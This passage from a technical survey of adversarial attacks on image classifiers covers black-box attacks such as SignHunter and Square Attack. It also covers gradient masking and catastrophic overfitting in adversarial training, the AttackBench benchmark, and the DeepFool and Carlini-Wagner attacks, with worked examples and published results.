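The first column gives the number of finite-difference estimates used for each step, and each attack could take up to 300 steps. With the setting in the last row, an attack could therefore use about 2.5 million estimates per photograph, although most attacks succeeded well before the limit.

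SPSA and NES are indistinguishable here, since one percentage point is one photograph. ZOO did much worse, but Uesato and colleagues ran it without the techniques its inventors had added for ImageNet, which choose promising pixels and reduce the number of values to estimate. Uesato and colleagues considered the choice among gradient-free optimisers relatively unimportant.

The number of estimates per step, or batch size, matters more. When Uesato and colleagues held the total number of evaluations constant, attacks with large batches took longer to find their first adversarial examples but eventually found them more reliably. With a fixed total, larger batches mean fewer but less noisy steps. They used a batch size of 8,192 in their main experiments because they wanted a dependable test of robustness rather than an attack that needed few evaluations. They also used these attacks to expose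 gradient masking.

### SignHunter: estimating only the signs

FGSM discards the magnitudes of the gradient, so an attacker who estimates them does unnecessary work. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly show how much less information the signs contain. Suppose a model told the attacker how many of the d guessed signs were wrong. Each answer is one of d + 1 numbers, and d signs have 2^d possible combinations, so identifying them all takes at least

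d / log₂(d + 1)

answers. That is 82 for an MNIST digit, 266 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 14,900 for the 299-pixel photograph.

A classifier's loss doesn't give an exact count of the wrong signs, because it also depends on the gradient's magnitudes. One wrong sign on a sensitive pixel can affect the loss more than a hundred elsewhere. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to estimate the count from the loss, but found that search methods designed for exact counts failed with approximate ones. Their successful attack, SignHunter, only checks whether the loss has increased.

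SignHunter starts with a random sign vector and flips all of its signs. It keeps the flip if the loss is at least as high as before and undoes it otherwise. It then does the same with halves, quarters and smaller blocks, as RayS does, down to single pixels. For a linear model of four pixels with the gradient (3, −1, −2, −4), a search starting from all pluses goes like this:

| Prediction | Flipped | Signs tested | Gain per unit of step | Decision |
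|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | (+, +, +, +) | −4 | start |
| 2 | all | (−, −, −, −) | 4 | keep |
| 3 | first half | (+, +, −, −) | 8 | keep |
| 4 | second half | (+, +, +, +) | −4 | undo |
| 5 | pixel 1 | (−, +, −, −) | 2 | undo |
| 6 | pixel 2 | (+, −, −, −) | 10 | keep |
| 7 | pixel 3 | (+, −, +, −) | 6 | undo |
| 8 | pixel 4 | (+, −, −, +) | 2 | undo |

Flipping the pixels one after another from the same start would find the best signs in five predictions. In general, this takes d + 1 predictions, while SignHunter takes about 2d. But after three predictions, SignHunter has a gain of 8 out of a possible 10, while the one-by-one search is still at −2. Making the large improvements first helps an attack that can stop early.

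SignHunter can stop as soon as the label changes, because every sign vector it tests is already a full perturbation of size ε. SPSA, by contrast, uses its small test moves mainly to measure the slope.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that SignHunter is at least as effective as FGSM after a complete pass if the measured changes in loss rank the directions in the same order as the true gradient would. As shorthand, they say a complete pass takes 2d predictions, where d is the number of input dimensions. The theorem's exact formula rounds this up to a power of two, which gives 2,048 for MNIST. On ImageNet, 2d far exceeds the 10,000 predictions they allowed, so the guarantee did not apply there.

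They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with the three L-infinity limits from the damaged-sign experiment:

| Images | Attack | Failures | Average predictions, successes only | Average predictions, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SignHunter | 0% | 11 | 11 |
| MNIST | NES | 63% | 235 | 6,387 |
| CIFAR-10 | SignHunter | 7% | 121 | 813 |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 37% | 313 | 3,897 |
| ImageNet | SignHunter | 2% | 579 | 767 |
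| ImageNet | NES | 26% | 1,536 | 3,737 |

The last column counts each failure as 10,000 predictions, as Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly do in their overall comparison. This changes the CIFAR-10 result most, raising SignHunter's average from 121 to 813 because it failed on 7% of the images. The final version of their paper, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (2020), reports averages of 12 for MNIST and 579 for ImageNet.

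The gap between SignHunter and NES is probably partly due to how NES was set up. NES failed on 37% of CIFAR-10 images here, whereas Uesato and colleagues used it to reduce their network's accuracy to 0%. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave NES only 10 to 100 estimates per step and tuned it on an artificial loss function instead of the networks. SignHunter has no settings to tune, which is also an advantage for someone who can't experiment on the target beforehand.

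SignHunter is weaker under an L2 limit because it has to spread the perturbation evenly. An L2 limit of 3 lets it change each of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels by only 0.107, whereas NES could concentrate most of its change on a few important pixels. SignHunter's average on MNIST rose to 1,064 predictions. On ImageNet it failed on 23% of photographs, compared with 11% for Bandits, a gradient estimator that exploits similarities between neighbouring pixels and successive steps. But it beat true-gradient FGSM under an L2 limit on CIFAR-10, failing on 21% of images where FGSM failed on 32%. When it succeeded, it used an average of 692 predictions, about a ninth of 2d.

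### Square Attack: no estimate at all

An attacker can also skip the gradient and simply try changes until one helps. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do this with random search. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attack works as follows:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe and colour channel.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the perturbation throughout the square to +ε or −ε at random.
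3. Run the model once. Keep the square if the margin falls, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the budget runs out, using smaller squares as the attack proceeds.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, so they are 50 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 photograph. The attack halves their area eight times in a budget of 10,000 iterations, starting after iterations 10, 50 and 200, and the final squares are three pixels wide. Every candidate changes each input value by exactly ε, as FGSM does, except for values near 0 or 1.

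A square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly when the perturbation covers all of its inputs. A changed region of 6 by 6 pixels contains the whole of a 3 by 3 filter at 16 positions. A 3 by 12 region has the same area but contains the filter at only 10 positions, and a 2 by 18 region never contains it.

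Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each of these choices on a ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05. When they replaced the squares with the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, the average number of predictions rose from 73 to 401. When they kept the squares but started from random noise instead of stripes, the average rose from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

They also compared the attack with SignHunter on three ImageNet networks, with the same limit and a budget of 10,000:

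| Network | SignHunter: average | SignHunter: median | Square Attack: average | Square Attack: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 471 | 95 | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 129 | 39 | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 95 | 43 | 31 | 1 |

These averages include only successes, but each attack failed on at most 1% of photographs, so this hardly affects the comparison. The averages are much higher than the medians because a few difficult photographs take thousands of predictions.

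The scores clearly help the attack. RayS, which uses only labels, needed a median of 296 predictions on a ResNet-50 with the same limit, compared with Square Attack's 11. The figures come from different papers, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

The median of 1 on VGG-16 means that, at a limit of 0.05, random stripes changed the label on at least half of the photographs before the attack had learned anything from the scores. A prediction takes less computation than a gradient call, so the gradient would not have saved any computation on these photographs.

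### What one gradient is worth in predictions

The line search in minimal-perturbation FGSM takes the same number of predictions wherever the signs come from, so the comparison depends on what the signs take to obtain. The combined coarse-and-fine search took nine predictions on the three-pixel classifier. If we use that figure for the line search, and count a gradient as two to five predictions, the totals are:

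| Source of the signs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Photograph, 299 × 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient call | 11–14 | 11–14 | 11–14 |
| One-sided differences, or flips one by one | 794 | 3,082 | 268,213 |
| Two-sided differences | 1,577 | 6,153 | 536,415 |

The attack takes over 110 times as much computation with two-sided differences as with the gradient on a digit, and at least 38,000 times as much on the photograph. This ratio grows with the size of the image because the computation for a backward pass, relative to a forward pass, stays the same. A wasteful line search reduces the ratio. If the search takes 115 predictions, as the fine grid did, the ratio for the digit is only about 14.

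These totals assume that the attacker wants every sign. With a poorer direction the attack needs fewer predictions but a larger step, and the earlier formulas give a rough idea of the exchange. Suppose that the photograph has a threshold step of 0.001 along the true signs, that the model is linear, and that all the derivatives have the same magnitude. An attacker who averages random directions, as SPSA does, and then takes the signs would get:

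| Predictions for the estimate | Signs correct | Threshold step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.8% | 0.065 |
| 2,000 | 52.4% | 0.021 |
| 20,000 | 57.7% | 0.0065 |
| 200,000 | 72.9% | 0.0022 |
| 536,406 | 84.1% | 0.0015 |

To succeed within a limit of 0.05, this attacker needs about 340 predictions. The limit is 50 times the best possible step of 0.001, so a direction with 2% of the best direction's gain is enough. Real attacks on Inception v3 need a similar number of predictions, with averages of 579 and 471 for SignHunter and 197 for Square Attack. The 0.001 is also realistic, since it is close to FGSM's median on this architecture in the 2017 comparison, assuming that the attack there used signs. The calculation is only a guide, because networks are not linear over a step of 0.05, and squares and stripes exploit regularities in images that random directions miss.

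The number of predictions that one gradient saves therefore varies. For an undefended ImageNet network and a limit of 0.05, it saves at most a few hundred on a typical photograph, and sometimes none. For a perturbation as small as FGSM's, it may save several hundred thousand.

Adding a line search to the end of a fixed-limit attack does not close this gap. Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, so unless its first pattern worked, its final pattern has usually only just crossed the boundary at 0.05, and shrinking it is likely to restore the original label. The attacker could instead rerun the attack at smaller limits, but every failed run uses the full budget of 10,000 predictions. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that score-based attacks designed to minimise the perturbation need significantly more queries than fixed-limit attacks, so they include only one perturbation-minimising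 attack of this kind in their comparison.

### Score-based attacks in 2026

Gradient estimation and random search are still the two main approaches. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this division, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes both as common. The second paper also calls score-based attacks generally stronger and harder to defend against than label-only ones, though it cites a 2018 paper for this.

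The standard score-based attack also has a fixed perturbation limit. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the attack by this limit and a query budget, and the attack succeeds if it makes the margin negative without exceeding either.

All three papers propose defences that disturb the information in the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the model's *logits*, the raw scores before their conversion to probabilities, by a random factor. A positive factor leaves the label unchanged but can reverse a comparison between the margins from two queries. Suppose Square Attack tests a new square that lowers the margin from 0.40 to 0.38. If the model multiplies the first margin by 1.0 and the second by 1.2, the measured margin rises from 0.40 to 0.456, and the attack discards a useful change. If the factor varies from query to query, the attacker can average repeated predictions, but each comparison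 then requires more queries.

Such a defence does not move the decision boundary, so the smallest successful perturbation stays the same. The line search in minimal-perturbation FGSM still works because it uses only the predicted labels. The defence therefore does not hinder an attacker who already has the gradient's signs.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six existing score-based attacks to the internal representation of a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in steps. In a simplified demonstration, NES with eight queries per step fooled the target in only 10 of 100 runs, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class.

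## Adversarially trained networks: when one gradient misleads

Developers can train a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. If they make those examples with a single gradient step, the network's gradient may become a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples, in which case minimal-perturbation FGSM searches in the wrong direction.

### What the 2014 result measured

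Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that gives equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version:

0.5 · L(x, y) + 0.5 · L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that adversarial training reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The training used a step of ε = 0.25 and made new examples against the current network throughout. A network trained instead on images with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε still got 86.2% of FGSM examples wrong.

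The 17.9% error rate measures resistance to FGSM, the attack used in training. A network can lower this error in two ways. It can move its decision boundary away from the images, which makes it more robust, or it can change its gradient so that the sign step no longer causes a misclassification, while other perturbations of the same size still do.

The paper contains one hint of the second possibility. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM examples made on the original network, slightly more than when the examples were made using its own gradient. An attack should normally work better with the target's own gradient. Later work found much larger differences.

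### Label leaking

Label leaking can also lower the FGSM error. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an example correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it doesn't. For the 2014 type of MNIST classifier, at most 79 of the 10,000 test labels leaked, so leaking explains little of its improvement.

Label leaking disappears if the attack uses the predicted label, or if it takes several steps, probably because the resulting patterns are harder to recognise. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) finds that starting the attack from a random point during training also prevents it. Label leaking is therefore easy to avoid, but a network without it can still have a misleading gradient.

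### Repeated gradient-sign steps

Kurakin and colleagues also used an iterative attack, the *basic iterative method*, which starts at the original image and repeats

x_(k+1) = clip(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)))

where the clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. They set α to one brightness level and took 5 steps for a limit of 4 levels, 10 for a limit of 8 and 20 for a limit of 16. Each step takes one gradient call.

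They trained an Inception v3 network on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, which do not use the true label. This table shows accuracy on ImageNet at four limits, in brightness levels:

| Attack | Network | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Undefended | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Trained | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
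| Iterative, least likely class | Undefended | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Trained | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | Undefended | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative method | Trained | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network is about 77% accurate on clean images and almost as accurate against one-step attacks. Adversarial training makes little difference against iterative attacks, and the trained network does slightly worse than the undefended one under the basic iterative method.

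*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) uses the same repeated steps but usually starts from a random point within the limit, and testers often run it from several starting points. "Projected" refers to the return to the permitted region after each step, which under an L-infinity limit is the clipping described above. If one gradient takes as much computation as two to five predictions, the attacks compare as follows:

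| Attack | Gradient calls | Prediction calls | Equivalent in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-step FGSM | 1 | 1 | 3–6 |
| Minimal-perturbation FGSM, whole levels up to 16 | 1 | up to 16 | up to 18–21 |
| Basic iterative method, limit of 16 levels | 20 | 1 | 41–101 |
| PGD, 50 steps from each of 10 starts | 500 | 10 | 1,010–2,510 |

### Gradient masking

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined the same trained Inception network. They argue that single-step training has a "degenerate" solution, in which the network lowers its training loss by weakening the attack. This is a form of *gradient masking*, where a model's local gradient is a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples.

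After one gradient step, the loss reached 19% of the loss from a strong iterative attack on the undefended network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient nearly vanishes under defensive distillation, but here its average norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The one-step attack was weaker because the gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction.

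Their error rates on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 16/256, show how much this matters:

| Attack | Gradient calls to the target | Undefended network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step computed on Inception v4 | 0 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random start, then one step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

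On the undefended network, the target's own gradient is much better than a borrowed one. On the trained network, it is worse.

The random start in this experiment moves every pixel up or down by half the limit. The attack then computes the gradient at the shifted image and uses the other half for a sign step. Where the two signs differ, the moves cancel, so about half the pixels return to their original values. This would halve the attack's average effect on a linear model, but it raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, still with one gradient call.

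The three-pixel cat-and-dog classifier shows why. Its margin on the original image is 0.4, with a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5), so an attacker should darken the first pixel. Suppose training adds a small ripple, so that brightening the first pixel lowers the margin at a rate of 1 while the pixel is within 0.01 of its original value, but raises it at the old rate of 2 outside that range.

The gradient at the original image is now (−1, −1, 0.5), so FGSM brightens the first pixel. The answer stays "cat" along this direction up to ε = 1. Along the correct direction, the answer changes at ε = 0.123, compared with 0.114 before the ripple. The classifier is about 8% more robust, but an attack that uses the gradient at the original image finds no adversarial example in this range.

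A random move of 0.05 takes the first pixel out of the ripple, and the gradient at the new point has all three signs right. A further step of 0.20 makes the network predict "dog", even if all three random moves went the wrong way.

Small steps from the original image can fail where this attack succeeds. With steps of 0.02, an iterative attack brightens the first pixel, gets the correct gradient, darkens the pixel back to its original value, and repeats the mistake. The other two pixels keep moving, but at a limit of 0.25 the network still classifies the image as "cat". Something similar may explain why, on the trained Inception network, one step from a random start beat two steps from the original image.

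As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues also train on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, because the network being trained cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own gradient. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%. It did not protect the network against iterative attacks or the random-start step when the attacker used the network's own gradient.

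They also trained an MNIST network on their random-start examples. It classified more than 90% of such examples correctly but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Single-step training that works, until it collapses

Three years later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a different random start makes single-step training effective. They draw each pixel's starting change uniformly from −ε to ε, take one sign step and clip the total change to ε. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for a limit of 8/255 and tested them with PGD, using 50 steps from each of 10 starts:

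| Starting point in training | Training step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| 7-step PGD training | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training took about 12 minutes with one step and 69 minutes with PGD. Each single-step update needs two backward passes, one for the perturbation and one for the weights, while an update with 7-step PGD needs eight.

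Gradient masking could still explain strong results under PGD. Wong and colleagues therefore also tested small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which determines whether any perturbation within the limit succeeds. At a limit of 0.1, it confirmed that 96.8% of digits were safe with single-step training and 96.7% with PGD training. Gradient masking cannot inflate these figures, because the method proves that no successful perturbation exists for those digits.

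The two rows with 0.00% show *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to about zero during training while its accuracy under FGSM rises. Stopping early preserves some of the robustness, and training from the original image then gives 38.86% accuracy under PGD instead of 0.00%.

A random start does not remove the problem. In the experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delays the collapse from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that a random start also fails at larger perturbation limits.

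In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the collapse by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the single-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust during the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so training does little to correct the change. This fits the degenerate solution described by Tramèr and colleagues, in which the training loss stays low because the attack has become weak.

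Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsing network loses almost all the features it had learned to share between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a particular trigger. These accounts may describe different aspects of the same event.

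### Remedies

*GradAlign*, the remedy in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a high value of

cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y))

where η is a random perturbation within the limit. The term keeps the gradient at the original image similar to the gradients around it, which is also what minimal-perturbation FGSM needs to find a good direction. It makes each training step more expensive.

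The same paper argues that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation of the loss more accurate. With a uniform start and a step of ε, the average squared change per pixel after clipping is two thirds of ε², so the perturbation's L2 norm is about 18% smaller than FGSM's.

N-FGSM is evidence that perturbation length does not fully explain the collapse. *Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced the method, which draws noise from a range that can be wider than the perturbation limit, and treats the noise as a way of varying the training images. N-FGSM also omits the final clipping, so its perturbations are typically longer than FGSM's, yet it helps prevent the collapse. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) also removed the clipping from random-start training. Accuracy under PGD rose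 from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest limit they could use without a collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to the fixed step size rather than the step's direction. For each training image, they look for the smallest step along the gradient's sign that changes the predicted label, and train on the result. This method uses minimal-perturbation FGSM for training and requires extra predictions for each image.

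Pan's remedy combines a modified training loss with a reset. If accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value, the weights return to their running average. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with a limit of 8/255, for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
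| Smallest successful step (Kim and colleagues) | 38.33% | 18.83% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Plain FGSM training scores above zero here because the benchmark uses the best checkpoint from training. Averaging the weights adds about six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, so some of the gaps between methods may come from averaging rather than the attack.

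Searching for the smallest step helped only slightly, possibly because the smallest successful perturbation is often well below the limit, so training includes few larger ones.

Pan's method roughly matches the best PGD result in about half the training time. None of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, compared with two of four without the reset. Pan notes that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

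### What a bad direction does to the search

An error in the signs affects every prediction that minimal-perturbation FGSM makes. On the original three-pixel classifier, without the ripple, one wrong sign has these effects:

| Direction | Wrong sign | Threshold step |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1, −1) | None | 0.114 |
| (−1, +1, +1) | Third pixel | 0.160 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | Second pixel | 0.240 (0.267 without clipping) |
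| (+1, +1, −1) | First pixel | None |

With the second sign wrong, the margin first falls at a rate of 1.5, which alone would give a threshold of 0.4/1.5 = 0.267. But the second pixel reaches 0 at a step of 0.2, where the margin is 0.1, and clipping then stops that pixel from raising the margin further. The margin then falls at a rate of 2.5 and reaches zero at 0.240. More predictions along that line cannot lower the result to 0.114. If the first sign is wrong, the search finds nothing, and the tester may conclude that the model is robust.

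Kurakin and colleagues' figures suggest how common this could be on their adversarially trained network. The iterative attack, limited to 4 levels, left only 7.5% of photographs correctly classified, while a single step of 16 levels left 73.9%. So for at least 66.4% of the photographs, some perturbation within 4 levels succeeds although a single gradient-sign step of 16 fails. Single steps of 2, 4 and 8 levels did no better, so searching through those sizes would probably also fail on most of these photographs.

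Catastrophic overfitting complicates the picture, because a fixed step can fail even where the search succeeds. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested different step lengths along the FGSM direction as a CIFAR-10 network collapsed:

- **Before the collapse**, longer steps fooled the network more often, as one would expect.
- **During the collapse**, steps of every length they tested became less effective, and accuracy was about the same for all of them.
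- **After the collapse**, about 20% of the full step fooled the network most often, and longer steps worked less well.

The search cannot help much in the second phase, because the direction is poor, but in the third phase it can find successes that fixed-step FGSM misses. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, 20% of the full step is 1.6 levels, or about 0.006. Foolbox's default grid tests a step of 0.006 on its sixth prediction, but the first step in a grid with a spacing of 0.01 is already too large. Bisection that first checks the full step may misclassify the direction as harmless.

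If the masking affects only the immediate surroundings of the image, a tester can still use just one gradient call by computing the signs at a randomly shifted copy and then searching from the original. On the three-pixel classifier with the ripple, a shift of 0.02 is enough for the search to find the true threshold of 0.123. This would not help if the gradient were misleading throughout the region.

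### A cheap first test, and the checks that should follow

If minimal-perturbation FGSM fools a supposedly robust network on most images with small steps, the tester can skip a full PGD test, which would take hundreds of gradient calls.

The search can also reveal one kind of masking. Kim and colleagues took images that a network still classified correctly after the full FGSM step and measured what share it misclassified at a shorter step. They tested 100 points along the direction for each image, which takes one gradient call and 100 prediction calls. The share was zero throughout training for two networks trained with multi-step attacks, and high for the single-step network when it collapsed. A low share does not prove robustness, because the direction may be useless at every step length.

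*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats FGSM results mainly as a possible sign of gradient masking, particularly if FGSM finds adversarial examples that multi-step attacks miss. It recommends using diverse attacks and running them for enough iterations to converge. Pan's experiments show the danger of using too few iterations. During the collapse, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was defeating the network. In another run, accuracy on the held-out images was high even under 10-step PGD, although the network had lost its robustness on the test set.

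Tramèr and colleagues advise testing every defence on adversarial examples made with its own gradient and on examples made on other networks. If a defence does worse on the examples from other networks, its gradient is probably misleading. Gradient-free attacks provide a similar check.

Taking more gradient steps does not correct a poor choice of loss. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that PGD and its adaptive version, Auto-PGD, which they describe as almost universal benchmarks, can miss adversarial examples because they maximise cross-entropy. In one of their examples, a perturbed image has 30% probability on the correct class and 20% on the next, so the attack fails with a loss of 1.196. Another perturbation of the same image leaves 35% on the correct class but puts 57% on a single wrong class, so it succeeds with a lower loss of 1.057. Their attack therefore uses the gap between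 the correct class and the strongest wrong class as its objective, and they report better results than earlier gradient attacks.

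## AttackBench: comparing attacks by the gradients and predictions they use

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose the networks, settings and number of calls for its tests, so perturbation sizes from different papers are hard to compare. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024; presented at the AAAI conference in 2025) limited 102 implementations of about 20 attacks to the same number of calls to the network and ranked them by how small their perturbations were. The benchmark includes FGSM with a search for the smallest successful step, alongside attacks that compute up to 1,000 gradients per image.

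### The networks and the call budget

The benchmark uses five CIFAR-10 networks:

- an undefended WideResNet-28-10
- a network with a certified defence, which can prove that some images are safe within a given limit
- an adversarially trained network meant to resist unfamiliar attacks
- a network whose defence obfuscates the gradient, a form of gradient masking
- a network that combines adversarial training with data augmentation

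For ImageNet, AttackBench uses an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks, one of them from Wong and colleagues' work on single-step training. All attacks are untargeted and are run on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

Each attack may use up to 2,000 passes per image, with forward and backward passes counted equally. A prediction call uses one pass and a gradient call uses two, so an attack can make 1,000 gradient calls or 2,000 prediction calls. Foolbox's old FGSM grid, with one gradient call and up to 1,000 prediction calls, would use up to 1,002 passes.

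AttackBench uses a wrapper around the network to count passes without changing the attack's code. Once the budget runs out, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack stops making progress but doesn't crash. The wrapper also saves the smallest adversarial example passed to the network, even if the attack returns a larger one.

FGSM and PGD need a perturbation limit in advance, so AttackBench runs them repeatedly with different limits. Under the L-infinity norm, it starts at 1/255, doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one limit that fails and one that succeeds, it bisects between them. On the three-pixel cat-and-dog classifier, whose threshold step is 0.114 (about 29/255), FGSM would fail at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and succeed at 32/255, so the search would then bisect between 16/255 and 32/255.

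Cinà and colleagues describe a search of ten runs, but they report 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image for FGSM. Those figures fit 20 runs, each with one gradient call and one prediction call. Storing the gradient and reusing it would take 21 forward passes and one backward pass, a total of 22 instead of 60.

### The optimality score

To score an attack, AttackBench plots the network's accuracy against the perturbation limit and measures the area A under the curve. A smaller area means that the attack succeeds with smaller perturbations. The score for one network, called *local optimality*, is

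(ρ · ε₀ − A_attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − A_best)

where ρ is the accuracy on clean images. The "best" curve uses the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, and ε₀ is the limit at which this curve reaches zero. Both areas stop at ε₀. The average over several networks is the attack's *global optimality*.

For each image that the network originally classifies correctly, the formula counts the amount by which the attack's perturbation falls below ε₀, or zero if it doesn't. The score is the sum of these amounts divided by the same sum for the best perturbations. Suppose the best perturbations for three such images are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, so ε₀ is 0.04. An attack that needs 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 scores (0.02 + 0.01 + 0) / (0.03 + 0.02 + 0), or 60%.

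One hard image can change the score a lot. If the best perturbation for the third image were 0.20 and the attack needed 0.25, the score would be 0.35/0.37, or 95%, with the same results on the other two images. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are 10% too large. The best curve is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so an attack could score 100% and still miss smaller perturbations.

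### DeepFool: a new linear estimate at every step

Attacks designed to minimise the perturbation compute new gradients as the image changes. One of the simplest is DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed to measure robustness on large datasets.

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to each wrong class. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the L2 version:

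distance to class ℓ ≈ |f_ℓ − f_y| / ‖∇f_ℓ − ∇f_y‖₂

where f_y is the score of the original class and f_ℓ the score of the wrong one. The attack moves to the estimated boundary of the nearest class, computes new gradients there and repeats until the label changes.

Comparing the classes avoids FGSM's error on the two-pixel, three-class classifier, where it moved toward "fox" although "dog" was closer. An L-infinity version of DeepFool, which divides by the L1 norm, estimates a distance of 0.1 to "dog" and 0.127 to "fox", so it chooses "dog". In L2, "fox" is slightly closer, at 0.139 compared with 0.141 for "dog".

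The repeated estimates correct for curvature. For example, a margin that changes as 0.4 − 3.5ε + 7ε² along a fixed direction reaches zero at ε = 0.177. The gradient at the start gives an estimate of 0.114, the gradient at 0.114 gives 0.162, and the gradient at 0.162 gives 0.176. All three estimates fall short of the boundary, the last only slightly, so the attack needs a small extra push to change the label.

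DeepFool needs a separate gradient for each class it considers. In AttackBench's L2 tests on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the original code averaged 4 forward and 24 backward passes, while Foolbox's version averaged 81 forward and 80 backward passes. Both scored 67.2%.

After the first step, DeepFool takes the shortest path from the current image to the estimated boundary, which may not lead to the boundary point closest to the original image. It also stops as soon as the image is misclassified. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) therefore classifies it as a heuristic that is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

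### Carlini-Wagner: searching for a penalty weight

The Carlini-Wagner attack combines the two aims, a small perturbation and a wrong label, in one quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖ + c · max(margin at x + δ, 0)

The second term is a penalty that disappears once a wrong class overtakes the correct one. (The formula in the FMN paper discussed below has "min" where the attack needs "max". With "min", the penalty would be zero at the original image and the attack would have no reason to move.)

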